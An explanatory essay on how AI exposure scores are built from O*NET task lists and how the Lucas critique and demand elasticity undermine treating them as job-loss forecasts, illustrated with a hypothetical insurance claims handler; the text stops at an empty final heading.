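# Forecasting AI's effect on work when jobs adapt to AI and to the forecasts

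## What an AI exposure score measures and how it becomes a jobs forecast

An AI exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work artificial intelligence could do or substantially speed up, as a share of either the occupation's tasks or its working time. Researchers have published many such scores in recent years. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) lists the OECD, the International Monetary Fund, the International Labour Organization and the World Economic Forum among the bodies that rely on exposure scores to describe which workers AI may affect.

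People often infer job losses from the score. An exposure forecast, meaning a prediction about jobs or wages that starts from an exposure score, also needs assumptions about how much customers will buy, how firms will divide the work, what the job will pay and who will want it. These change as AI spreads. Some can change even earlier, because employers and students read the forecasts too, and a student who believes a profession is doomed may train for another. Judging an exposure forecast therefore requires knowing something about what the score measured and what the forecaster assumed would stay constant.

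### Jobs as lists of tasks

Exposure scores treat an occupation as a list of tasks, which are units of work activity such as reviewing a document. The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave this approach its modern form in 2003, when they argued that computers replaced people in routine tasks and complemented them in non-routine thinking and in dealing with others. Questions about tasks are easier to answer than questions about whole jobs. For example, there is no good answer to whether AI can do a claims handler's job, but whether it can halve the time it takes to draft a particular kind of letter can be answered, or nearly so.

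The lists almost always come from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Its sources include people who hold the jobs, occupational experts, employers' job postings and machine learning. Version 30.2, from February 2026, covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs. The tasks fall under about 2,000 detailed activities that recur across occupations, which O\*NET groups into 332 intermediate activities and then 41 general ones. O\*NET also rates each task's importance, relevance and frequency. O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026) lists new task ratings for 205 occupations in the August 2026 release, so most of the ratings are older, and some of the jobs will have changed since they were rated.

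The level of detail at which raters judge work affects their ratings. The detailed activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques across a counter and an online merchant who works entirely at a computer. A single rating of whether AI speeds up that activity will be wrong for one of them.

### The 2023 rubric

The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Most of the team worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The title is a pun on the idea that the "generative pre-trained transformer" may be a "general-purpose technology", like steam or electricity. The team assessed whether large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems inside chatbots, could speed up each of the 19,265 tasks then in O\*NET.

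Their rubric starts from a worker of average expertise who has a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful model of the time. The model can take in about 2,000 words and knows nothing of the past year unless the user supplies it. The rater then asks whether the model would cut the time for the task by at least half at equivalent quality. Quality is equivalent if the person who receives the work would neither notice nor care that an LLM had helped. The answer puts the task in one of four classes:

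- E0, no exposure. The model saves less than half the time, or saves it only by making the result worse. Physical work falls here, and so does work that needs a great deal of human contact. One example in the instructions is repairing equipment after an inspection, since more than half of that task requires hands.
- E1, direct exposure. The chatbot alone halves the time. Typical cases are writing and editing text or code, translating, and summarising documents of medium length.
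- E2, exposure through software. The chatbot alone does not halve the time, but it is easy to imagine a program built on top of it that would, for instance one that searches a company's own files. Prescribing allergy medicine is an E2 task in the instructions: the model can suggest diagnoses and draft the prescription, and a human still has to make the final decision.
- E3, exposure through images. The time falls once the worker also has a system that can read and create pictures. In the analysis Eloundou and colleagues fold this class into E2.

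They admit that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They set it high partly because they guessed that real savings would be smaller than estimated.

The researchers and contractors experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models used the rubric to label the detailed work activities and a subset of the tasks. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, used it to label every task within its occupation. Each task could receive one of three values, and the human and GPT-4 labels matched about 66% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their human raters knew the models well but knew little about most of the occupations.

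The next step turns labels into numbers. Eloundou and colleagues compute three versions for each occupation, and name them with Greek letters:

- α counts E1 tasks only, as a lower bound.
- β gives an E1 task the value 1, an E2 task the value 0.5 and an E0 task the value 0.
- ζ gives E1 and E2 tasks the value 1, as an upper bound.

An occupation's score is the weighted average of its task values, and tasks that O\*NET marks as "core" usually get twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. The weights don't otherwise reflect a task's importance, which helps to explain why barbers get a fairly high score, a result the researchers call curious.

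β is the version that most later work uses, and its half weight carries more than it seems to. It stands for how much credit a task should get today for a speed-up that needs further investment. Mouchel and colleagues, who re-scored the whole of O\*NET in 2026, argue that no data can settle that question. In their own index the answer decides the headline. At the half weight they count fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores imply, and if only direct exposure counts they count more. The half weight also blurs what a given score means. A β of 0.5 fits an occupation in which half the tasks are E1 and the rest E0. It fits equally well an occupation in which every single task is E2 and a chatbot alone would halve the time for none of them.

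In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that around 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and around 19% in occupations with at least half. They also estimated that an LLM on its own could greatly speed up about 15% of all tasks, and an LLM with software built around it between 47% and 56%. The 2024 version of their paper, *GPTs are GPTs*, published in *Science*, estimated that LLMs with only a simple interface might affect the majority of tasks in about 1.8% of jobs. That share rises to just over 46% when existing and likely future software is counted. Nearly all of the larger figure therefore depends on software built around LLMs, some of which did not yet exist.

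The meanings of the classes have since changed. In 2023, a task that required current facts from the internet was E2. The 2026 rubric of Mouchel and colleagues describes a standalone system that browses the web, plans its work and operates ordinary office software, so the same task can now be E1. Even with the 2023 wording, ratings depend on which AI model assigns them.

Eloundou and colleagues define exposure as a proxy for potential economic impact, and leave open whether AI helps or replaces the worker. They don't predict when firms will adopt LLMs. They also write that most of their analysis fails if a list of tasks is a poor description of how people do most jobs. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) traced how later studies and policy work used the scores. They found that these caveats were often dropped, and that readers used the scores to answer questions the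 rubric wasn't designed for, such as which workers need protection and which regions are at risk. They argue that even an updated score would be a signal rather than a forecast.

### Capability, usage and the government's categories

The 2023 scores are capability scores, which are judgements about what AI could do. Observed usage measures which tasks people bring to an AI system, based on records of its use. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) describes the first as what workers could be doing with AI and the second as what they are doing with it. A capability score may credit AI with tasks that it handles badly in a real workplace. Usage records understate what AI can do wherever organisations are slow to adopt it, and they cover only one company's customers.

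Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, built a usage measure at Microsoft from 200,000 anonymised American conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot, all from January to September 2024. They used an LLM to match each conversation to O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, once for what the user was trying to achieve and once for what the AI did in response. In 40% of conversations the two sets of activities had nothing in common, which is a reason to keep them apart: helping someone with an activity is different from performing it. An activity enters the score only if it makes up at least 0.05% of usage. Its contribution is then the product of three things:

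- how often the AI completed the user's task;
- how often it could handle at least a moderate share of the activity;
- how important the activity is to the occupation.

Tomlinson and colleagues call the result an "AI applicability score". Across occupations, weighted by employment, it correlates at 0.73 with the 2023 capability scores, so the two approaches produce broadly similar rankings. The researchers say it would be a mistake to conclude that occupations in which AI itself performs much of the work will lose jobs or pay, because that depends on business decisions that are hard to predict and on kinds of work that do not exist yet. Their data also come from a single free chatbot, in a year when models were much weaker than they are now.

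In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further towards a forecast by presenting their "observed exposure" as a measure of displacement risk. Displacement means that people lose work or jobs because a machine takes over their tasks. A task counts only if the 2023 scores rate it as feasible and Claude's work-related traffic contains at least 100 instances of it. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use in which a person works alongside the AI gets half. An occupation's figure is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes. In computer and mathematical occupations, the 2023 scores put 94% of tasks within reach of LLMs, but observed exposure is 33%. Legal constraints, software requirements and human checks can all keep a feasible task out of the records, so the gap does not only reflect the limits of the models.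 For example, the 2023 raters marked authorising drug refills as fully exposed, and Massenkoff and McCrory agree that an LLM could speed it up, but they have not seen Claude do it.

Because of the feasibility filter, a task that the 2023 raters thought impossible for AI cannot get a positive value, however much people use AI for it. The usage measure therefore cannot serve as an independent check on the capability scores. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) raises the same objection to a similar hybrid score and does not treat it as independent evidence of adoption. The usage data are also sparse. Mouchel and colleagues found a positive value for only 7.6% of the tasks they could match to Anthropic's data. A zero may mean that AI is useless for the task or that people use another company's AI product for it.

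In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), which combines five existing sources, some of them capability scores and some usage measures, to sort occupations by rank into four groups. The groups are relative, so an occupation in the top group ranks above most others but may not be highly exposed in absolute terms. The Bureau cautions that the categories do not estimate worker replacement or the probability of adoption, forecast productivity, or separate automation from assistance. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the warning extends to forecasts of employment and wages. The Bureau also notes that its capability sources describe AI as it stood in mid-2023 at the latest. All five sources treat an occupation as a bundle of independent parts, so they leave out bottlenecks and dependencies between tasks.

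The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes projections of future jobs as a separate product. Its factsheet, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, describes them as what would happen under stated assumptions. One assumption is that productivity and technology advance much as they have in the past, and staff depart from it for AI only where the evidence is convincing. Slides from the Bureau show that staff used two sets of exposure scores, one of them from Eloundou and colleagues, to pick out the occupations that AI was most likely to affect, and then researched what would happen to employment there. They expected AI to reduce employment in several business and office occupations and to have a mixed effect in computer occupations. TechInformed reports that in the projections released alongside the categories, computer and mathematical occupations grow by 7% over the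 decade, compared with close to 4% for all occupations. Computer and mathematical occupations are among the most exposed on both the Microsoft and the Anthropic measures, so the Bureau's staff evidently do not assume that a high score means employment will fall.

Massenkoff and McCrory found a slight link between their measure and the Bureau's previous projections. Projected growth was 0.6 points lower for every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, which they count as some validation because the projections were independent of their work. The two are not fully independent, because the Bureau's staff had the 2023 scores when they chose which occupations to study. But the 2023 scores alone show no such link, so their use in both probably does not explain it.

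### From a score to a headcount

Others treat the step from tasks to jobs more loosely. In California EDD's *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*, the head of the state's employment agency welcomed the Bureau's new categories as a tool for seeing where tasks "and possibly employment" may change. Whether a change in tasks also changes employment depends on a good deal of economics, which a hypothetical example can illustrate.

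An insurance claims handler works 40 hours a week on four tasks. The insurer introduces an AI system that halves the time two of the tasks take, with no change in quality, and has no effect on the other two.

| Task | Hours before AI | Hours with AI | Meets the 50% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing documents | 16 | 8 | yes |
| Writing letters | 8 | 4 | yes |
| Phoning claimants | 8 | 8 | no |
| Deciding disputed claims | 8 | 8 | no |
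| Total | 40 | 28 | |

Two of the four tasks meet the test, so exposure is 50% by number of tasks. Those two tasks fill 24 of the 40 hours, so exposure is 60% by hours. The AI saves 12 hours, or 30% of the week. All three percentages correctly describe the same job and the same AI, so a headline could report any of them. If the document review needs special software that can reach the insurer's files, it becomes an E2 task, and β is 37.5% by number of tasks and 40% by hours.

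The 30% comes from assuming that AI exactly halves the time for two tasks, not from the score. The rubric tests only whether AI saves at least half the time, so AI might save anywhere from half to all of the time on an exposed task, and up to just under half on an unexposed one. With 24 exposed hours and 16 unexposed ones, the weekly saving could be anywhere from 12 hours to just under 32, or 30% to almost 80%, even if every label is right. The saving could also be below 30% if raters overestimate what the tool does in practice, as Eloundou and colleagues suspected they would.

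Suppose that the 30% is right all the same, and that the insurer employs 100 handlers. They supply 4,000 hours a week. With AI the same claims take 2,800 hours, and at 40 hours each that is work for 70 people. Hence the forecast: 30% fewer handlers. In symbols, the number of handlers is

N = Q × h ÷ T

where Q is the number of claims per week, h the hours of handling that a claim requires and T the hours that one handler works. AI lowers h by 30%. N falls by 30% only if Q and T stay where they were and nothing else happens to h.

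That is a strong condition. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, a review of theory and evidence, conclude that the effect of a technology on jobs depends on how far productivity gains raise demand, how much of the work the technology automates and whether new tasks emerge. Effects on pay depend on whether AI makes expert skill scarcer or opens the job to more applicants. An exposure score contains information about one of these things, the feasibility of automating or speeding up existing tasks. Anyone who moves straight from the score to "30% fewer handlers" has to hold the following fixed:

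1. Output. The insurer handles the same number of claims, to the same standard, although each claim now costs less to handle. Nobody buys more insurance because it has become cheaper, and nobody files a claim that was once too much trouble.
2. Job content. Each claim still requires the same four tasks, one person still does all four, and the working week stays at 40 hours. No new task appears, such as checking the AI's letters for mistakes. Even so, the job changes somewhat: the 70 remaining handlers spend about 57% of their week on phone calls and disputed claims, up from 40%.
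3. Wages. A handler costs the insurer what a handler cost before. If pay fell, the insurer might keep more people and put off buying the next piece of software. If pay rose, it might do the reverse.
4. Worker skills. Handlers are exactly as quick and as accurate as before on the tasks that AI leaves to them, although they now do more of that work each week, and the tool helps a newcomer and a veteran equally.
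5. The worker pool. The same number of people, with the same qualifications, are able and willing to do the job. The tool does not let less experienced applicants in, and the forecast itself does not frighten students away.

The example also assumes that the insurer has bought the system and that all 100 handlers use it, which no capability score measures. If only half of them used it, the saving would be 15%, and the same arithmetic, with the other five assumptions unchanged, would leave 85 handlers.

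## The Lucas critique and its application to exposure forecasts

Instead of guessing at output, pay and job content one by one, a forecaster can compare how employment changed in occupations with high and low exposure scores and project the difference into the future. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas explained why such a projection can fail even when the past difference is real and perfectly measured. His argument, known as the Lucas critique, was about government policy, so applying it to AI takes some care.

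### Lucas's argument

Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) dealt with the large statistical models that economists then used to compare policies. In his notation, such a model is

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where yₜ is the state of the economy in period t, xₜ is whatever the model takes as given from outside, such as tax rates, and εₜ is a random shock. F is the form of the equations. θ is the set of numbers in them, for example the share of each extra dollar of income that households spend. Economists estimated θ from past data. To evaluate a policy, they put the new tax rates into x, left θ alone and computed the result.

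This works only if θ is invariant, meaning that it stays the same under the change in question. Lucas saw no reason to expect that. The numbers in θ summarise decisions by households and firms, and people make those decisions with some view of what taxes, prices and incomes will be. When the government adopts a different policy, people who understand it revise their view, and then their decisions. Lucas therefore proposed a different structure:

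xₜ = G(yₜ, λ, ηₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ)

Here λ describes the rule that governs policy "and other 'shocks'", and ηₜ is a random departure from the rule. A change in λ alters both the values of x and θ itself. A simulation that uses the old θ captures only the change in x.

Lucas was comparing the true structure of the economy before a policy change with its true structure afterward, and he stressed that he was not complaining about poor estimates. Measurement errors in jobs' exposure scores are therefore a separate problem, and fixing them would not answer his objection.

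### How the value of a tax credit depends on what firms expect

One of Lucas's examples is the investment tax credit, which lets a firm deduct part of the price of a new machine from its tax bill. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much investment such credits cause, implicitly treating every change in the credit as permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight a recession wants firms to see it as temporary, so that they buy now rather than later.

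A machine that costs 100, with a credit of 10, illustrates the effect of that difference. Lucas took a cost of capital of 14% a year and depreciation of 15% from Hall and Jorgenson. Without a credit, using the machine for a year costs the firm 29, of which 14 is financing and 15 is wear. A permanent credit lowers the price of machines to 90 this year and every year after, so the annual cost falls to 26.1. If the credit will be gone next year, the firm pays 90 now, plus 12.6 in financing. At the end of the year a new machine costs 100 again, so the firm's worn one is worth 85, and the year has cost the firm only 17.6.

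Expectations also matter when no credit is on offer. A firm that thinks one may arrive next year has a reason to wait, which effectively makes buying today more expensive. The table applies Lucas's formula to the same machine under three beliefs about the credit. It leaves out the tax on profits, which would multiply every figure in the last column by the same factor.

| What firms believe about the credit | Cost of a year's use, no credit now | Cost of a year's use, credit now | Fall in cost |
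|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody expects it, and once granted it is permanent | 29.0 | 26.1 | 2.9 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | 30.7 | 17.6 | 13.1 |
| Almost certain to switch on or off every year | 37.5 | 17.6 | 19.9 |

The extra capital firms want is the fall in cost multiplied by the slope of their demand for capital, which is the same in every row. The credit's effect is therefore about 4.5 times as large in the middle row as in the top row, and about 7 times as large in the bottom row. Lucas assumed firms adjust fully within a year, and thought more realistic delays would probably reduce the 4.5 somewhat. He still concluded that the true stimulus might be several times what Hall and Jorgenson's estimates indicated.

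The measured response of investment to a credit is a reduced-form estimate, which relates two observed quantities without modeling the decisions behind the relation. It therefore cannot predict the effect of a credit with a different expected life. A structural model states people's aims and constraints and computes how their choices change under new conditions. Here it includes the slope of demand, the depreciation rate and the firm's forward-looking calculation, and it can predict the new credit's effect if firms' beliefs about the credit are also known.

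Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In his version, a supplier sees the price of its own product rise and cannot tell whether demand for that product has grown or all prices are going up. It raises output by β × τ² ÷ (σ² + τ²) for each unit of unexpected price rise, where τ² is the variance of prices between markets, σ² is the variance of surprises in the general price level, and β is the willingness to supply more when the relative price is better. If the two variances are equal, the response is half of β. If policy then becomes erratic and σ² triples, the response falls to a quarter of β. The slope of the estimated curve changes even though suppliers' tastes and technology have not. A steady, fully expected rise in inflation has no effect on output.

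### Haavelmo and Marschak

Lucas wrote that the founders of econometrics had anticipated most of his criticisms. Trygve Haavelmo had discussed the problem in terms of what he called autonomy in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). He gave the example of a driver on a flat, dry road who measures exactly how fast a car goes for each position of the accelerator. The driver can use that relation to keep to a set speed, but it doesn't explain how the engine works, and it fails as soon as any working part changes. The laws that explain the engine have more autonomy because they still hold when a part wears out or the road turns uphill. Haavelmo's contribution was to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. A relation is autonomous with respect to some class of changes, so we can't say whether it is invariant without specifying the change.

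In his 1953 essay *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction*, Jacob Marschak asked how much of the economic structure a decision-maker needs to know. His main example was a monopolist who pays a tax on its product. In a simplified version, the firm can charge a price of a − cq if it sells q units, and its only cost is a tax of t per unit. Its profit is then (a − t)q − cq². The firm can learn a − t from past sales, and it doesn't need to know a and t separately as long as the tax stays the same. If the tax is about to rise by a known amount, the firm can subtract the rise from a − t and still doesn't need to know a. It would need to know a if the government imposed a price ceiling instead, because it would then have to know how many units customers want at that price.

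Many policy questions can be answered with a few combinations of structural quantities, without a complete model, a lesson James Heckman later named "Marschak's maxim". Lucas made expectations central and showed that the policies simulated in the 1970s would change the behaviour that the simulations assumed was fixed.

### The argument applied to exposure forecasts

The simplest statistical exposure forecast uses an equation such as

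gᵢ = a + b × sᵢ + eᵢ

where gᵢ is the growth of employment in occupation i, sᵢ its exposure score, and eᵢ everything else. The forecaster estimates b from recent years and then applies it to future ones. In Lucas's terms the question is whether b is really b(λ), with λ now standing for what AI can do, what it costs and what employers expect of it. The case that it is rests on four premises.

Exposure scores describe tasks as employers organised them before AI, because the raters start from O\*NET's existing task lists. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) adds that if firms rewrite jobs as the technology spreads, an occupation's exposure may change, and a score fixed at the occupation level cannot reflect that. How far jobs have already moved from their descriptions will vary a good deal between, say, software developers and roofers.

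Existing estimates of b, the link from score to jobs, come from one period, since generative AI has been in wide use only since late 2022. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, most research of this kind ranks occupations by exposure or usage and compares the trends of the more and less affected, and the results so far are inconclusive. The estimates also depend on what else the researcher controls for. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) reports that the 2023 scores and other occupational measures have limited power to predict changes in firms' job postings after controls for firms' characteristics, while its own measure, of exposure to AI agents, does predict lower growth in postings. This doesn't prove that b has drifted over time, because the older scores may have partly been picking up which kinds of firms employ which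 occupations. Either way, the evidence for treating b as a constant of the labour market is weak.

The link between exposure and employment results from choices by workers and firms, such as a manager's decision not to replace someone who leaves or a graduate's decision not to apply. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by Alex Imas and a co-author, gives an example of how such choices break the link. Suppose that automating one task costs a firm $10 million. If it is the last task in a job that people still do, the investment saves the whole salary. If 19 other tasks remain, the firm still needs the worker and has much less reason to spend the money. The task and AI's ability to do it are the same in both cases. Lucas assumed that people choose optimally, which many economists dispute, but the argument about exposure requires only the weaker assumption that choices respond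 to circumstances.

AI changes those choices, but how much depends on the time frame. Mert Demirer and co-authors build a model in which workers' skills, wages and job boundaries are fixed in the short run, and firms can change job boundaries only in the long run. Treating all three as fixed is reasonable in a forecast for next quarter but not in one for 2035. For the years in between, whether it is reasonable depends on how costly it is for a particular firm to reorganise. An insurer with a decades-old claims system and a union agreement may keep the handler's job as it is for years, while a new competitor designs the job around AI from the first day.

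The estimated link therefore may not hold later. The critique does not establish which way the link will move, so it gives no reason to think that exposure forecasts exaggerate job losses. Gans (2026) examines the problem for wages in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*. The usual regression of wages on exposure treats the activities an employer pays a worker to do as fixed. If firms tend to split the most exposed jobs into specialist roles, part of the specialists' higher pay will appear in the regression as an effect of exposure. If firms instead merge the remaining activities into one broad role, the error is different and often has the opposite sign. Gans shows that the regression can even show a gain where the effect is a loss, or the reverse, and that researchers cannot infer the sign of the error from exposure alone.

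### Whether AI counts as a change of regime

Lucas's conclusion concerns policy, and he treated technology separately in a footnote. He noted that not all drift in θ comes from people adapting, and that a random walk, a series of unpredictable steps, probably describes shifts in production caused by technological change well. On a strict reading, his critique therefore excludes the arrival of AI. AI changes what firms can produce with given inputs, which is a change in F itself, so no theory of expectations is needed to see that old estimates will become less accurate.

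Other parts of the paper allow a broader reading. Its general premise is that decisions vary with any series that matters to the decision-maker, and Lucas's λ covers policy and other shocks alike. The price and quality of AI form such a series, and employers can see which way they have been moving. The insurer in the earlier example might decline to train a new handler because it expects better tools next year, just as a firm might put off buying a machine because a tax credit could be on the way. The fall in recruitment would then come from a belief about future AI, but a regression would show it as an effect of whatever AI could do at the time. If the belief changed, recruitment would change too, even if the score and the software stayed the same.

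AI therefore alters the estimated link in two ways. It changes what firms can do, which is ordinary technical change, and it changes what firms and workers expect, which was Lucas's point. The change in expectations is harder to deal with for AI than it was for taxes. Lucas thought economists could forecast responses to a change of rule if everyone understood the rule. He doubted they could do so for a novel policy, and he suggested it might be impossible to work out what rule firms had in mind when the 1962 tax credit appeared. Nobody has announced a rule for the progress of AI, and employers, workers and researchers hold different views of it.

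### Who has made the argument about AI

Economists who write about AI and jobs often use this reasoning but rarely name Lucas. One who does is Yong Suk Lee of the University of Notre Dame, in *Position* (Lee 2026), a paper addressed to machine learning researchers. Lee lists several problems that machine learning shares with economics, including prediction when the underlying process changes, and mentions the critique once, giving "structural breaks and the Lucas critique" as economists' names for such problems. Lee later writes that the relation between exposure to automation and what happens to workers "will likely evolve", but attributes this to the rapid improvement of AI, which is the kind of drift that Lucas put in his footnote. Lee treats firms' and workers' adaptation separately, as problems of adoption and feedback.

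Others come closer to Lucas's mechanism without naming it, by pointing to something that analysts take as given but firms choose. Gans objects to treating the set of activities as fixed. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that labour markets set a price for jobs, not tasks, so the effect of AI depends on how costly it is to separate a task from the rest of the job. Among the assumptions that the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh reviews in his lecture *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (Australian Treasury, 2026) is that the boundaries between tasks are fairly stable. He expects AI to redraw them.

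### Evidence that the critique is small in practice

The evidence that estimates fail in the way the Lucas critique describes is mixed. In 1995 Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the literature that cited Lucas and found almost no evidence that policy changes had made estimated relations fail in this way. Keynesian economists had reached a similar view of the 1970s, the decade that made the critique famous, and attributed the joint rise of inflation and unemployment to causes other than changed expectations. If the effect was hard to find for monetary policy, perhaps the relations estimated in an exposure regression will also remain stable.

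There are two good replies. Jesper Lindé, in *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (2001), generated artificial data from an economy built so that the critique held, and found that the standard test often failed to detect it in samples of realistic length. Glenn Rudebusch argued in 2005 that estimated relations had stayed stable across changes in American monetary policy because those changes were modest enough that even forward-looking people would have altered their behaviour only a little. If stability depends on the size of the change, a tool that saves a claims handler an hour a week might leave b about where it was, but one that takes over most of the document review would be a much larger change than the ones Rudebusch studied.

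Lucas conceded that simple forecasts work while conditions persist. He called the short-term success of the big models unquestioned and attributed it to forecasters' repeated corrections. They ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated equations often and shifted them up or down after a run of errors. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had turned this practice into a formal method in which the parameters θ take a random step each period and recent observations count for more. Forecasts for the next few quarters can then be quite accurate, although uncertainty about the distant future grows without limit. The same method would suit occupational employment, and re-estimating b every year to see how far it moves would also give an analyst some evidence of how serious the critique is for AI.

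Lucas warned against relying on slow drift, however, because some policy changes cause θ to jump. His example was a temporary income tax surcharge. The insurer might face a similar jump if a vendor releases software that can open the company's own files, making thousands of hours of document review automatable within a month.

A more recent objection is that a large enough model could learn the structure from data, without an economist having to assume it. The blogger kawine reports in *Economists are becoming scaling-pilled* that Imas and Arpit Gupta trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on data from a simulated economy, and that it forecast far better than the standard statistical method. The forecasting result is impressive, but the method needs data from past regimes. Researchers can run a simulated economy as often as they like under different conditions,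 while the labour market has been through the arrival of generative AI only once and is still in the middle of it.

Marschak's maxim is the most useful answer to the critique because it limits what a forecaster must model to what the question requires. Suppose that half of the insurer's handlers already use the AI system and management wants to know how many hours it will save next month by giving it to the rest. If the two groups do similar work, the measured saving among current users is nearly enough, and nobody has to model the demand for insurance. By contrast, forecasting how many claims handlers the country will employ in ten years requires modelling nearly everything that the "30% fewer handlers" forecast held fixed. Estimated structural models, such as that of Althoff and Reichardt (2025), are attempts to include some of these factors.

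### Predicting anyway

If people adapt in ways that past data do not reveal, long-range prediction may seem pointless. Lee sets out a version of this view, in which markets will allocate tasks and workers without anyone's forecast as prices, wages and organisations adjust, and distant forecasts are either infeasible or irrelevant. The view has some merit, since people became web designers without needing a forecast of how many there would be.

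Lee replies that the adjustment itself depends on predictions, because firms that invest in AI, workers who retrain and investors who value companies all act on beliefs about the future. If researchers decline to forecast, these people will use worse forecasts, some of them sensational. Their reactions to forecasts can change the outcome, which is a separate problem for forecasters. The adjustment may also harm some people even when it ends well on average. GovAI's *Predicting AI's Impact on Work* argues that governments need forecasts too, because officials who wait for the effects to appear may act too late if the effects come quickly.

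A second problem is that an exposure forecast may be a conditional estimate presented as a prediction. Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* uses the distinction between counterfactuals and forecasts to examine a criticism of Lucas's own programme. Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon had shown that the method Lucas and Thomas Sargent recommended was itself open to the Lucas critique. Comparing policy rules as if someone could impose them from outside ignores that governments choose their rules for reasons and that the public has expectations about those choices. Such a comparison shows what would happen under each rule, but forecasting also requires predicting which possibility will come about. Similarly, "30% fewer handlers if nothing else changes" is a legitimate answer to a "what if" question, but it doesn't justify forecasting 30% fewer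 handlers without that condition.

Surveys suggest that economists disagree mainly about how AI's capabilities will affect jobs, a disagreement that more precise exposure scores would do little to settle. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagreed about the economic effects mainly because they held different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress. Chandar, in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, describes a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 economists. All of them expected AI to raise productivity, but five predicted a net loss of jobs, eight no change and two a net gain.

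Lee recommends that forecasters give ranges rather than single numbers, because a 10% chance that an occupation shrinks sharply calls for a different policy from a small average decline. Lee also wants them to publish forecasts at several horizons and score them repeatedly as the data arrive, with a rule that penalises confident errors more heavily than cautious ones.

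## How time saved on tasks turns into more or fewer jobs

The forecast of 30% fewer claims handlers assumed that the insurer would use all the time AI saves to cut staff. The insurer might instead lower its prices and attract more customers, or have the same handlers spend longer on disputed claims. The same AI system can therefore shrink or enlarge the workforce, and the exposure score is the same in both cases.

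### Demand for a cheaper product

In the formula N = Q × h ÷ T, AI lowers h, the hours of handling per claim, to 0.7 of its old level. Suppose that handlers' wages are the insurer's only cost and do not change, and that competition forces the insurer to pass the whole saving on to its customers. The price of cover then also falls to 0.7 of its old level. The effect on sales depends on the demand elasticity, written ε, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. If ε is the same at every price, and claims rise in line with sales, the lower price multiplies Q by 0.7^(−ε). Employment changes by the factor

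0.7 × 0.7^(−ε) = 0.7^(1−ε)

At ε = 0.5 the factor is 0.84, so the insurer needs 84 of its 100 handlers. At ε = 1 the extra claims exactly offset the time saved, and all 100 stay. At ε = 2 the factor is 1.43, and the insurer needs 43 more handlers. An elasticity of one is the dividing line between losing and gaining jobs, however many hours AI saves. Economists often call the case above one Jevons' paradox, after the discovery that more efficient steam engines increased the total use of coal.

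Real insurers don't meet all these conditions. The first row of the table repeats the results above, and each later row changes one condition.

| Conditions | Handlers needed at ε = 0.5 | at ε = 1 | at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages are the only cost and customers get the whole saving | 84 | 100 | 143 |
| Customers get half the saving | 76 | 82 | 97 |
| The AI system costs 10% of the old price | 78 | 88 | 109 |
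| Handlers' wages are 10% of the price | 71 | 72 | 74 |

The last row is the most realistic for claims handling, because most of a premium goes to the claims themselves. If wages for handling make up 10% of the price, a 30% saving on them lowers the price by only 3%. At an elasticity of 2, that brings in 6% more business. Keeping all 100 handlers would take an elasticity of almost 12. For small savings, employment rises only if ε, multiplied by the share of the price that pays for the work and by the fraction of the saving that customers receive, is greater than one. Elastic demand can therefore protect private tutors' jobs far better than claims handlers' jobs, because a tutor's time makes up most of what a family pays.

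The forecast also depends on whether it uses the price elasticity of demand for one firm or for the whole market. An insurer that cuts its price before its rivals do takes customers from them, so its sales may rise sharply even if people buy hardly any more insurance overall. Once the rivals have the same software, it loses that advantage, and only the increase in total demand remains. Growth at the first firms to adopt AI is therefore weak evidence that an occupation will grow.

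Elasticity can also change as prices fall. Someone who starts insuring a home because cover has become affordable won't buy a second policy for the same home, so demand that rises strongly after the first price cut may barely rise after the third. An insurer that wants 43 more handlers may also have to raise pay to find them, which would reverse part of the price cut.

These conditions apply even to scores that try to measure automation directly. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates work by how readily AI companies could train a system to do it through reinforcement learning, in which the system improves by trial and error. The index leaves out tasks that AI would merely help with, so it comes closer to measuring displacement than most. According to the paper, it still does not predict net employment, which also depends on whether the wages saved would cover the cost of building the training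 environment and on how much demand for the remaining tasks rises when output gets cheaper.

### Where the freed time goes

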